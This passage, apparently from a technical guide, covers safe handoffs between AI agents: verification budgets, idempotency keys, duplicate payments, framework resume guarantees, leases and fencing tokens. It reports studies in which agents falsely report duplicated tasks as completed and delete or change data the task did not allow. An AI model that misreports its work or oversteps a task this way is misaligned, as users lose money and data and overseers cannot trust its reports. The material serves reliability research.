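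Dates were of limited use. Nakayashiki added the date of the latest record to every memory, which showed that three of the six sources had changed. Even so, the agents looked up the prohibition slightly less often than before, though the difference could be chance. A successor can learn from a date that a source has changed, but not whether the change matters to its decision.

Agents also neglected the prohibition only when they had few lookups. They checked it in 5.3% of episodes with one lookup, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. The rates for one and two lookups were well below what random choice would have given, while the rate for four was above it. Models also differed widely. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the prohibition every time, so redirecting a lookup brought no improvement.

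All of these tests come from one author and use short, invented scenarios, so they don't show how often real constraints go out of date. If that is rare, agents may be right to check other things instead. The agents also erred on the side of caution, avoiding an action that had become acceptable. In the order service, a successor might keep the old field name in the invoicing code after the user has withdrawn the instruction to keep it. That would be untidy but less harmful than ignoring an instruction still in force, and a quick search of the user's later messages would prevent it.

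### Concentrating a small budget

When there aren't enough resources to check every claim, dividing effort equally among them can leave them all unsettled. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, tested this on 100 school maths problems, each with one answer from the model Qwen3-8B. Their three checks, from least to most compute, were looking for a readable final answer, solving the problem again and comparing results, and solving it again five times and comparing with the majority answer. An answer was certified only when there was enough evidence that it passed all three.

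On small budgets, dividing the effort evenly certified almost nothing, because most answers had some evidence but not enough. An adaptive method certified more by concentrating on answers it could settle cheaply. It also beat a version that ignored the prices of the checks. In the theory behind the method, the cost of certifying an answer on one criterion is proportional to:

price of the check ÷ (average score − required score)²

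An answer that exceeds the threshold by half as much therefore takes four times the effort to check. This formula applies to noisy checks that an agent has to repeat. A row count only has to be run once, which is another reason to prefer it to asking a model for an opinion.

A successor shouldn't copy the method's priorities, though. Xue and colleagues wanted to certify as many answers as possible, counting each equally. In a handoff, that goal would favor confirming a dozen trivial edits over examining the one database change that could lose customers' addresses. Certified answers could also be wrong, since the checks relied on the same model that wrote them.

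An agent's confidence can be a misleading guide to what to check. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) points out that a measure of uncertainty can be useful on average and still not be comparable from one case to another. A model that is "80% sure" about both a test result and a database may be wrong about them at very different rates. Confidence also doesn't measure *L*. In Nakayashiki's experiments, the claim that most needed a check was one that sounded settled.

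### An order of checks

The cost model gives a way to rank checks when effort is limited. For each claim, the successor divides the average saving by the price:

priority = [*pd*(*L* − *R*) − (1 − *p*)*fA*] ÷ *v*

A result below 1 means the check takes more effort than it saves. For the order service, the numbers might look like this if the successor plans to delete the old `addr` column next. All are illustrative guesses, with *d* at 0.9 and no false alarms.

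| Claim | *p* | *L* | *R* | *v* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staging rows are converted | 0.3 | 40 | 2 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| The tests pass on the current files | 0.2 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The invoicing instruction still stands | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| The delivery code should keep the old name | 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Code comments use the new name | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

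With 2 units available, the successor can run the first three checks but not the fourth. It can still avoid the loss by leaving the delivery code alone for now and recording the question as open. The ranking is only a rule of thumb, because one large check can be a better use of the available units than several small ones. With 3.5 units, for example, checking the rows and the delivery code avoids more loss than checking the first three claims.

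Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but a successor can get most of the benefit by asking about consequence, reversibility and dependence.

**Consequence** comes first because *L* varies far more than the other quantities. A false claim about customers' data or money can do hundreds of times as much harm as one about a comment. Prohibitions on the successor's next action also belong near the top, because ignoring a valid one could do harm and following an outdated one could spoil the plan.

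A check has to happen before any step that would make an error hard to repair. In a database migration, an unconverted row is easy to repair only while the old column exists, so the successor has to count the unconverted rows before deleting that column, but can do unrelated work first. The successor can also make a step reversible instead of checking it, for example by renaming the old column and deleting it a week later.

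Checks of similar importance should be ordered by **dependence**, starting with claims that many later steps rely on, because errors in them spread. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested this by planting wrong numbers in a pipeline of four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% when the same check ran after every agent and passed on its corrections.

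The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them. Still, in 87 of the 266 cases where an early check caught a wrong number, the next agent removed it without adding the correct one. A successor that refutes a claim should therefore write the correct value and its source into the notes, rather than just delete the old value.

Knowing how checks depend on each other can also reduce the number needed. If the tests turn out to be running against an old copy of the code, there is no point in studying their results. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system that checks artificial websites built for training agents. When it found one defect, it directed further checks to the kinds of defect most likely to be affected. With nearly the same number of tokens as a single general checker, it raised the share of tasks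 that could be completed from 70.4% to 87.4%. The system also scheduled repairs differently, so better ordering of checks explains only part of the gain.

The priorities change as results come in. If the row count confirms that the migration is complete, the successor has slightly more reason to believe the rest of the notes. If half the rows are unconverted, it should raise its estimate of *p* for every other claim the predecessor based on the same finished script, and some checks that weren't worth doing before may now be worthwhile.

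## Actions that have already changed the outside world

If the predecessor changed only files, a successor can restart by restoring the originals, but that won't take back a payment or an email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, notes that such effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it reviews offer any way to roll back.

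### When the reply never arrives

Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay a supplier. The bank moves the money, but the agent's process crashes before it saves the bank's reply, so its transcript ends with a payment request and no result. The successor can't tell from this transcript whether the supplier has the money, because the transcript would be the same if the request had never reached the bank or the bank had not yet acted on it. The crash happened in an ambiguous interval, the time between the bank's action and the agent's record of it, which may last less than a second.

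A receipt can show whether an action happened. It is a record, such as a transaction number, that the outside service creates when it carries out the action. A bank, for example, issues one only if the payment went through. If the transcript has no receipt, the successor can ask the bank for one.

An idempotency key is a unique label that makes it safe to resend a request, because sending it twice with the same key has the same effect as sending it once. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the original result and moves no more money. The successor has to use the predecessor's key, so the predecessor should save the key before sending the request. Some services store keys for only a limited time, so the key may no longer prevent a duplicate if the successor takes over days later.

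A compensating action makes up for an earlier one, as a refund does for a payment. The idea comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which proposes splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, so that short transactions can run in between instead of waiting. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or it runs compensating transactions to "amend a partial execution".

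Correcting an action doesn't erase it. A customer who gets a refund was still charged, and nothing makes a recipient forget an email they have read. The successor agent also has to know which steps took effect before it can compensate for them, since refunding a payment that never happened creates another error.

### Looking before repeating

When a reply is missing, the agent taking over can check whether the action happened and repeat it only if it didn't. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested, though the study covered only one model and two tasks.

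A much larger study, with 25,930 runs, shows when looking first fails. For *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built six simulated services for payments, email, support tickets, social posts, database records and software deployment. Nine models did routine jobs, such as billing several customers and notifying the finance team, while Li made chosen requests fail in controlled ways. A ledger recorded every action the services carried out, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

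The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate for eight of the models. Li reports the ninth, GPT-4.1, separately because it completed only part of the tests.

| What the service did | What the agent saw | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, but its reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Acted, but reported a server error | Error | 8% | 47% |
| Acted 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
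| Received one request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

If the action had already taken effect, the stronger models usually checked, found it and stopped. If the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent it again, so both requests took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking whether an action has happened can't by itself solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a request times out at time *t*₀. If the service never received it, the agent can finish the job only by resending the request, say within a time *T*. Now suppose the service did receive the request but acts on it only at *t*₀ + *δ*, and its listings take a time *λ* to show new actions. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same things in both cases until after it has resent the request. It therefore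 resends in both cases, and in the second case the late request creates a duplicate.

If the service guarantees a maximum delay, Δ, the agent can avoid this problem by waiting until *t*₀ + Δ + *λ* before it checks. When every late request took 90 seconds, a program that made agents wait 120 seconds gave the right result, with no duplicates, in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Li chose those delays, so the 84% doesn't apply to real services.

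A successor that takes over the next morning is in a better position, because a delayed request has probably gone through by then. If a harness restarts a crashed agent within seconds, the request may still be pending when the successor takes over. Li's agents also knew that they had just sent a request, whereas a successor without the transcript may not know to look for one.

Being able to look up earlier actions can even make duplication more likely. The stronger models duplicated 28% of non-repeatable actions that they could look up immediately and 31% of those that appeared in listings after a delay, but only 13% of those they couldn't look up at all. They usually asked a human operator when they had no way to look, but trusted an empty result when they could look.

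Li saw something similar with a program that came with a promise to check before any repeated request. With that promise, GPT-6 Sol asked for human help with late requests in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and its duplicates on those requests rose from 50% to 71%. The program's check couldn't detect requests still on their way either. A successor should therefore treat "not found" as unknown until enough time has passed for the request to arrive, and ask someone if the task can't wait that long.

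The predecessor's notes may not mention a duplicate. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The transcript can be incomplete too, because some connection software automatically resends a failed request without notifying the model. The transcript might then show one payment request when the bank received two. When Li added such retries, the share of runs with the right result and no duplicates fell from 72% to 50%.

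Li's tasks all ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. Removing that instruction raised duplicate actions from 12% to 22% on failures that a lookup could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models. A successor should therefore get the same instruction.

### Harm after ordinary failures

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures that agents had caused themselves while working in AppWorld's simulated apps, whereas Li caused the failures deliberately. These agents write blocks of code that make several changes. A block might add an item to a shopping cart, create an address and then fail while placing the order. The agent sees only an error, even though the first two changes have already taken effect.

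In 13,988 recorded runs, 1,897 code blocks failed after making at least one call to change something. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and made the same calls again. The researchers replayed a random sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before the failed block, just after it and at the end.

Database records confirmed that 145 of the 200 blocks had changed something before failing. Of the 143 whose outcome the researchers could determine, 30 led to a harmful recovery, meaning the agent then made a change the task didn't allow, and the agents repaired none of them. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate a harmful recovery rate of 24.6% (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

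In 20 of the 30 harmful cases, the agent repeated an action. In four others it deleted data unrelated to the task, and in six it made a wrong change for the first time. Some agents emptied a cart that the user had filled before the run began, and one created an address record with the text of a message in the street field. A program that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications across the whole sample but only 41% of the harmful recoveries. A successor that checks only whether it is about to repeat an action would miss unrelated deletions and new wrong changes.

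Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the partial failure caused all this harm, since an agent can order the wrong product even when nothing has failed. Nearly all of the 143 confirmed cases involved one shopping app, and 77 came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Only nine of the 200 sampled cases used models from 2026, so the rate could be quite different for current ones. In each case the same agent continued the work and could still see its own code and the error, whereas a successor that inherits only the files has less information.

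### Keeping the same key

In Li's original services, only two of the 11 kinds of action that weren't safe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Li then let all 11 accept one and changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a failure, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. They fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests that the network delivered twice. In 432 cases an agent resent a late request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

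Trofimov and Novikov had less success in a small pilot. They replayed 17 runs up to the failure and let gpt-oss-20b continue with a tool that would not repeat any operation whose identifier it had already received. The model caused harm in six of the 17 runs without the tool, five with it, and seven when it had to use the tool for every change. After rewriting its code, the model tended to give the same operation a new identifier, so the tool didn't detect the repeat.

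The pilot tested one small model with one prompt, so it doesn't contradict Li's results with stronger models. But a takeover may be closer to the pilot, because Li's agents usually repeated a request they could still see. A successor writes its own request and will probably invent a new key unless it can see the old one.

A program could instead derive the key from the request's content, such as the amount and the recipient. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have recognized every harmful action as a repeat in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the program compared requests. It would also have treated as repeats at least 250 actions that the tasks required, across 30 runs. For example, an agent that empties a cart after a rejected order has to add the same product again. Two identical payments to a supplier could also be either a mistake or payments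 for two separate invoices.

A better approach is for the harness to assign one key to each intended action, such as paying a particular invoice, and store it outside the conversation. Li recommends keeping one key per action and replacing any new key that the model supplies on a retry. A successor using the same harness then gets the right key without having to find it. Even so, a key can't stop an agent from paying the wrong invoice the first time.

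### What frameworks guarantee when a run resumes

Many developers leave all this to an agent framework, a software library that saves an agent's progress and resumes it after an interruption. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 major frameworks and found that none ensured each tool action happened exactly once. CrewAI users had reported duplicate emails, and n8n users had reported repeated charges after retries. These reports show that the problem happens in practice, but not how often.

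*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six guarantees that a framework should give and tests five frameworks against them. The tests used simple programs in place of language models, so a model couldn't have caused any of the failures. Khan also kept a separate record, outside each framework, of external effects. The table describes each guarantee in plain terms and gives an example of a failure where the tests found one.

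| Guarantee | What it requires | Failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A resumed run starts from the last saved state, or from an identical one rebuilt from the log | CrewAI rebuilt its state from the initial values |
| Effect exactly-once | No completed action happens again after an interruption or crash | LangGraph and CrewAI repeated completed work after a crash |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to an earlier decision and answers differently, the new answer counts | LangGraph ignored the new answer and used the old one |
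| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data that breaks the workflow's own format | LangGraph saved such data without a warning |
| Consume-once | One approval permits one action | LangGraph let several processes use the same approval |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same saved records make the same decisions | None in LangGraph, the only framework tested for it |

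CrewAI and LangGraph reran completed work, contrary to their documentation. LangGraph did this after a crash but not after a pause for human approval. LlamaIndex Workflows also reran earlier code when using one of its waiting features, but its documentation tells developers to make that code safe to repeat. Pydantic-graph avoided duplicates after a crash in the middle of a step only because it couldn't resume.

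One CrewAI test shows why a successor can't find duplicate actions by reading the saved state. The first step of a workflow finished, the second crashed, and CrewAI ran the first step again. The final counter was still correct because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from the beginning. Only Khan's separate record showed that the external effect had happened twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the workflow looked normal, and the successor would have had to check the card company's records to find the second charge.

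When 16 processes resumed the same run at once with only one approval, LangGraph carried out the approved action 16 times in each of ten tests. Khan has written an add-on that, when switched on, lets one process through and refuses the others.

Khan also tested DBOS, a durable-execution engine that records the result of each step and reuses it during recovery. DBOS passed every test Khan ran on it, though it took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval. In the crash test, however, Khan killed the process after DBOS had recorded the first step's result, so the test doesn't cover the ambiguous interval after an action has happened but before the engine has recorded it. An engine still needs an idempotency key or a lookup to handle a crash in that interval.

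These results apply only to the releases and features Khan tested, and they don't show how often the failures occur in real use. Before trusting a framework with payments, a developer can quickly check it for these failures by killing a run just after an external action, resuming it and counting the actions in the outside service.

### Finishing only what is still owed

The successor has to finish the job as well as avoid duplicating actions. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing both, called residual completion. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The first model picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms it, and the payment succeeds. A second model then takes over before anyone has sent the receipt.

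The first agent has paid INV-42, the invoice the user confirmed, but hasn't sent the receipt. The successor has to send only that receipt and confirm its delivery. Restarting the task would pay the invoice again. The successor also can't switch to a different invoice, because the user has confirmed this one, or report success before the receipt is sent.

Before the successor proposes anything, a program reads the original request, the transcript, the current state, the receipts from outside services and the descriptions of the available tools. It uses these to build a contract that states what has been done and what is still owed. Here, INV-42 has been chosen and the payment made, but the file `txn7.pdf` must still be delivered to the verified recipient. The contract allows the successor to send the file and check its delivery, but not to pay again. On conversational tasks, a language model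 helps extract the obligations from the request.

The successor can't change the contract, which is a separate list of what is owed. This matters because checking a plan by itself doesn't reveal what it leaves out. Suppose the successor proposes only to check the delivery status and tell the user that everything is finished. Both steps are allowed, so a program that checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Only comparing the plan with the contract would show that nobody has planned to send the receipt.

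Next, the successor has to submit a complete plan for the rest of the task. If the tools allow it, the successor can rehearse on an isolated copy of the environment to see realistic results without sending a real email. A plan often needs values that won't exist until an earlier step has run. For instance, the delivery check needs the sent email's ID, so the plan refers to "the ID on the receipt from the sending step" instead of copying the ID from the rehearsal.

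A program then compares the plan with the contract. If *O* is the set of obligations and cov(*v*) is the set that step *v* fulfills, the steps together must cover everything:

⋃ cov(*v*) = *O*

The program also rejects a plan that repeats a completed action, uses a value without a source, or includes a claim of success without evidence. It checks the plan before the successor can change anything outside, so the successor can't send half the messages and then discover that it lacks what it needs for the rest. If the program rejects the plan, the successor may submit another complete plan against the same contract.

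Finally, the program carries out the plan. Only live receipts count as proof of success, even if the rehearsal succeeded. After each call, the program checks the receipt before using any of its values in the next step. In the example, the task is finished only when the mail service confirms that it delivered the file. If a call fails after something outside has already changed, the procedure stops without undoing the change, and any later attempt needs a new contract based on the new state.

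### What the procedure achieved

Deng and colleagues tested the procedure on five sets of simulated tasks, including airline and retail customer service. GPT-5.4 mini started each task, and GPT-5.5 took over partway through, when some commitments were already fixed. The pair averaged 70.8% accuracy at 34.6% of the cost of using GPT-5.5 alone, which averaged 69.6%. A second pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 70.8% at 22.0% of the cost of using Sol alone, which reached 70.0%. The accuracy differences are small and varied between task sets, so the results are better read as similar accuracy for much less money.

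The researchers also added the parts of the procedure one at a time, using the same handoff points:

| How GPT-5.5 took over | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with no contract | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a contract, checking one action at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a contract and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| With live receipts and a check of the whole plan before any change | 70.8% | $38.80 |

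A direct takeover was much less accurate than GPT-5.5 working alone. This agrees with what Ganz and colleagues found when strong models inherited a weak model's programming work. The full procedure recovered the lost accuracy, and the largest gain came from the final stage.

However, not all of the savings come from better takeovers. GPT-5.5 took over in about 60% of runs on average, but in only about 20% of runs on two of the task sets. When it didn't take over, the cheap model's result was kept.

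The contract's usefulness depends on how completely it lists the task's obligations. Deng and colleagues audited a sample of contracts and found that they included 62 of the 68 changes the tasks required. The request implied the other six without naming the thing to change. Later checks blocked four of these runs, but the other two ended in a false report of success. The researchers also checked 50 plans that the program had approved and found no unsupported changes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%.

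The procedure can also miss an obligation to tell the user something, because telling someone a fact doesn't change any record that a tool can check. It suits tasks in which each tool has a clear effect and returns a receipt. It would be harder to apply to a request to make code easier to read.

### A receipt doesn't show that a payment was owed

Deng and colleagues say that their procedure preserves supported commitments without reconsidering whether they were desirable. Suppose the supplier sent the same bill twice under different numbers, and the user confirmed INV-42 without noticing that the company had already paid the other one. The bank's receipt would be real, and under the contract the successor would neither repeat nor reverse the payment, but would send a receipt for money the company never owed.

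The results suggest that the second model doesn't catch all of the first model's mistakes. When Sol took over from Claude Haiku 4.5, the pair scored 5.0 points lower than Sol alone. Deng and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the quality of the cheaper model's earlier work.

There are still good reasons not to let a successor reverse a payment on its own judgment. Mao and colleagues found that agents often damage correct work when someone wrongly blames that work, and Trofimov and Novikov found agents deleting things nobody had asked them to touch. A refund is also a new action, and a user who approved the payment hasn't approved the refund. A successor that doubts a payment should leave it in place, explain its doubts and ask someone with the authority to decide.

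Evidence that a payment was owed has to come from the invoice, the supplier contract or the user. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If a record later turns out to be wrong, someone can find and compensate for the payments that relied on it without reviewing every payment the agent has made.

### The half-converted database

In the order service, the script has converted 10,000 of the 20,000 staging rows. A contract for the successor might look like this:

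| Part of the contract | Contents |
|---|---|
| Done | 10,000 converted rows and six edited files |
| Still owed | The other 10,000 rows, a test for the sixth file and an answer about the delivery code |
| Not allowed | Changing the live database, renaming the field in the invoicing code, or deleting the old column while any row still depends on it |
| Proof of completion | Every row with an old address has the right new one |

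After making sure that the script has stopped, the successor should convert only the rows that have an old address and no new one. Rerunning the whole conversion would overwrite any address that a tester has corrected in the new column since the script ran. The successor should use the same condition to count the remaining rows, because otherwise a row with no address in either column would always be counted as unconverted.

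The ambiguous interval between an action and its record causes little trouble here. If the script crashed before recording its last batch, the successor can still check the database to see which rows have changed.

The problem is harder if the script also sent each batch of addresses to the delivery company. A converted row doesn't show whether the company received the message, and the last batch may have gone out just before the crash. If the script gave each batch an idempotency key and the company accepts them, the successor can resend that batch with the same key. Otherwise, the successor has to check the company's records, which may lag, or ask the company. Restarting the whole conversion could send every earlier batch twice.

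While the old column exists, the successor can also compensate by emptying the new column in the rows the script filled, provided nobody has edited them since. That would restore the database to its earlier state but wouldn't recall anything sent to the delivery company.

The conversion may still have been a mistake. The row count shows that the script copied the addresses, but it doesn't show whether the delivery company's software can read `shipping_address`. The successor should check this before converting the other 10,000 rows, because if the software can't read it, those rows will have to be reversed too.

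## Shared and isolated workspaces

The successor in the order service can safely finish the conversion only if its predecessor has stopped. Otherwise, both agents may convert the same rows or edit the same file at once. The successor also needs to know which changes its predecessor made, because a colleague or a third agent may have been working in the same folder.

### Why silence doesn't prove that an agent has stopped

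A silent agent may have crashed, but it may also be waiting for a slow test, or its machine or network may have failed. These cases can look identical from outside. In the early version of its hosted service, Anthropic couldn't distinguish a bug in the harness from a lost network message or a dead container. To find out which had happened, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which was rarely an option because the container often held a user's data.

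Kleppmann (2016) describes a timeout in a distributed system as just a guess that something is wrong. A program can freeze for minutes while its runtime clears unused memory. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds. A write can therefore arrive after its sender is presumed dead.

Many systems use heartbeats, short messages that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A missing heartbeat is as ambiguous as any other silence. If the harness dies, a conversion script it started may keep running. A heartbeat that arrives can also mislead, because the harness may keep sending them while the model repeats the same failed command for an hour.

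### Leases

If an agent could hold a task until it chose to release it, a crash would block the task forever. A lease avoids this by expiring. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time.

Leases were designed for workstations that kept local copies of files from a central server. A workstation might get a 10-second lease on a file, during which the server would let nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation became unreachable, anyone who wanted to change the file had to wait only until the lease expired. The same idea works for agents if the lease covers the right to change a project or a database. The harness renews the lease while the agent works, and a successor can claim it once the renewals stop and the lease expires.

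The holder has to stop slightly before the server thinks the lease has ended, because the grant takes time to arrive and the two clocks may differ. If the server grants a lease for a time *t*ₛ, the holder can rely on it for:

*t*꜀ = max(0, *t*ₛ − (*m*ₚᵣₒₚ + 2*m*ₚᵣₒ꜀) − *ε*)

Here *m*ₚᵣₒₚ is the time the message spends on the network, *m*ₚᵣₒ꜀ is the time each computer takes to process it, and *ε* is an allowance for clock differences. With a five-minute lease, two seconds for the message and three seconds for clock differences, an agent should stop writing after 4 minutes and 55 seconds unless it has renewed the lease.

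A short lease lets a successor start sooner after a crash, but the holder has to renew it more often. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a 10-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10% of what it was with no lease, and longer leases reduced it little further. An agent's renewals use almost no resources compared with its model calls, so the main danger of a short lease is that it can expire while the agent is only delayed.

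### Fencing tokens

A delayed agent may not detect that its lease has expired. Checking the lease just before each write doesn't solve this, because the lease can still expire if the agent freezes after the check or the network delays the write. etcd, a data store that programs use to coordinate, comes with a small demonstration that reproduces the problem.

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a client acquires the lease. The holder sends its token with every write, and the storage rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has received. The timeline below applies his example to the order service, using his tokens, 33 and 34, and a five-minute lease.

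| Time | Predecessor | Successor | Staging database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Gets the lease and token 33, starts converting | | Accepts batches with token 33 |
| 10:04 | Renews the lease, reads a batch of addresses, then freezes | | Half the rows are converted |
| 10:09 | Frozen | Gets the expired lease and token 34 | |
| 10:10 | Frozen | Sends token 34, then counts the rows | Records 34 as the highest token |
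| 10:12 | Wakes and sends its batch with token 33 | | Refuses the batch |
| 10:13 | | Converts the remaining rows with token 34 | Accepts the batches |

Without tokens, the database would accept the late batch. If the successor had already converted those rows and a tester had then corrected one of the new addresses, the batch would overwrite the correction.

The successor sends its token before counting the rows because the database refuses token 33 only after it has seen 34. If the successor counted first, a late batch could still be written between its count and its first write, and the count would be wrong.

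The storage has to check the token, which an ordinary database won't do by itself. A developer could keep the highest token in a table and have each batch check it in the same transaction that changes the rows. Most outside services, such as email providers, don't check tokens, so the successor still needs the precautions against duplicate actions described in the previous section.

Some tasks need less protection than this. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that keep data correct. A simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough to keep two agents from writing the same unit test, since the duplicate work wastes only a few cents. Two agents converting the same database may corrupt it, so he recommends fencing tokens in that case.

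*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) applies these ideas to coding agents. Each agent declares which files it intends to change, and a trusted program makes the edits for it. The program checks the agent's lease and token on every request, so it refuses an agent that has lost its lease even if the agent is still running. It also records the state of the project after each edit. If someone changes a file without going through the program, the next request fails because the project no longer matches the recorded state. Nikolaev tested the system on only six pairs of tasks, to see whether the mechanisms worked, and does not claim that it outperforms other systems. The system can't protect files from an agent that can edit them directly.

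### When agents manage their own locks

Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried letting agents coordinate through locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) describes how agents of equal status shared a file where each claimed a task and updated its progress. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, or failed while holding them. Some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents spent so much time waiting that they did only as much work as two or three.

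Cursor then dropped the locks and let any agent write, but rejected the write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. The third design gave the agents different roles. Planners create tasks, workers each finish one task without coordinating with the others, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin reports that hundreds of workers then pushed changes to one branch with few conflicts, and that in about a week they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. He doesn't provide measurements comparing the three designs, and better models or prompts may explain part of the improvement.

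A month later, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a simpler arrangement at Anthropic. Sixteen agents each worked on their own copy of the project in their own container. To claim a task, an agent added a text file with the task's name to a shared folder in version control. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the second agent had to choose another task. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000.

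Carlini's locks worked well while there were many separate tasks. When the agents began compiling the kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. The locks couldn't help because the kernel was one large task. Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. Each agent could then find and fix a different bug.

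In Carlini's description, an agent removes its own lock when it finishes, and locks don't expire. He also saw an agent accidentally kill every shell on its machine, including the loop that was running it. An agent that stops this way can't remove its lock, and later agents may skip the task because they think someone is working on it. A successor that finds such a lock should check when the agent claimed the task and whether it has pushed anything since. Having the harness take and renew a lease is safer, because the lease doesn't depend on the agent to release it.

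### One folder or several

Agents that share a folder see one another's edits immediately. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that two sessions in the same folder can overwrite each other's work or test code that is still changing. A successor in a shared folder may also inherit half-finished edits from several agents. `git status` lists the uncommitted changes but doesn't show who made them. If the successor finds eight changed files and the notes list six, the other two could be unreported work by its predecessor or another agent's edits.

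A common alternative is a Git worktree. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), worktrees give each agent its own working folder while sharing the repository's internal data, which takes much less space than full copies. Each worktree normally has its own branch, and someone merges them later. Osmani (2026) writes in *Long-running Agents* that Cursor's cloud agents work this way.

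But a new worktree starts from a commit, so it leaves out edits that the predecessor hadn't committed. If the harness gives the successor in the order service a new worktree, the successor may not see the edits to the six files and may conclude that nobody has started the rename, even though half the staging rows are already in the new format. Worktrees separate only files, so agents in different worktrees can still change the same database.

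Cleanup can destroy uncommitted work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which the harness deletes an agent's worktree when the agent finishes its tasks or reaches its step limit. An agent that reaches the limit halfway through an edit would presumably lose whatever it hadn't committed. If another agent may take over the work, the harness should save those edits before deleting the worktree.

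*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that copies the user's uncommitted edits into a new worktree and commits them there as a baseline. The assistant then works on top of that commit, and when it merges, it transfers only the changes made after the baseline. It also keeps its records in Git's branch names and settings, so it can find unfinished work after a crash.

A successor could treat its predecessor's edits the same way, committing them as a baseline in a new worktree so that its own changes stay separate from the inherited ones. If the predecessor is still running, its late edits go into the old folder and can't disturb the successor's work. Before merging, the successor should check whether the old folder still matches the baseline.

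The choice of workspace also affects what a successor can check:

| Question | Shared folder | Separate worktree |
|---|---|---|
| What did the predecessor leave? | All edits, mixed with other agents' | All edits if the successor gets the old worktree, only committed ones if it gets a new one |
| Who made an uncommitted change? | Usually unclear | The predecessor, if nobody else used the worktree |
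| Do the tests pass? | The code may change during the test | The code stays still |
| Does the work fit with other agents' changes? | The tests run on everyone's current edits | Unknown until someone merges the branches |

Neither workspace shows whether the predecessor has stopped.

### Tests of shared folders and worktrees

Geng and Neubig had a manager agent divide a project among several others, which worked either in separate worktrees or in one folder with instructions to keep to different files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a third arrangement, STORM, in which agents share a folder but a program checks every write.

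STORM gives each file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. It accepts a write only if, for every file *g* the agent has read:

version of *g* the agent read = current version of *g*

If any of these files has changed, STORM rejects the write. It returns the current contents of the file the agent tried to change and lists any other files that have changed, so the agent can retry.

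Both studies used Commit0-Lite, in which agents write software libraries from scratch, and PaperBench, in which they reproduce research papers. Geng and Neubig's results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Liu and colleagues' are for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All scores are out of 100.

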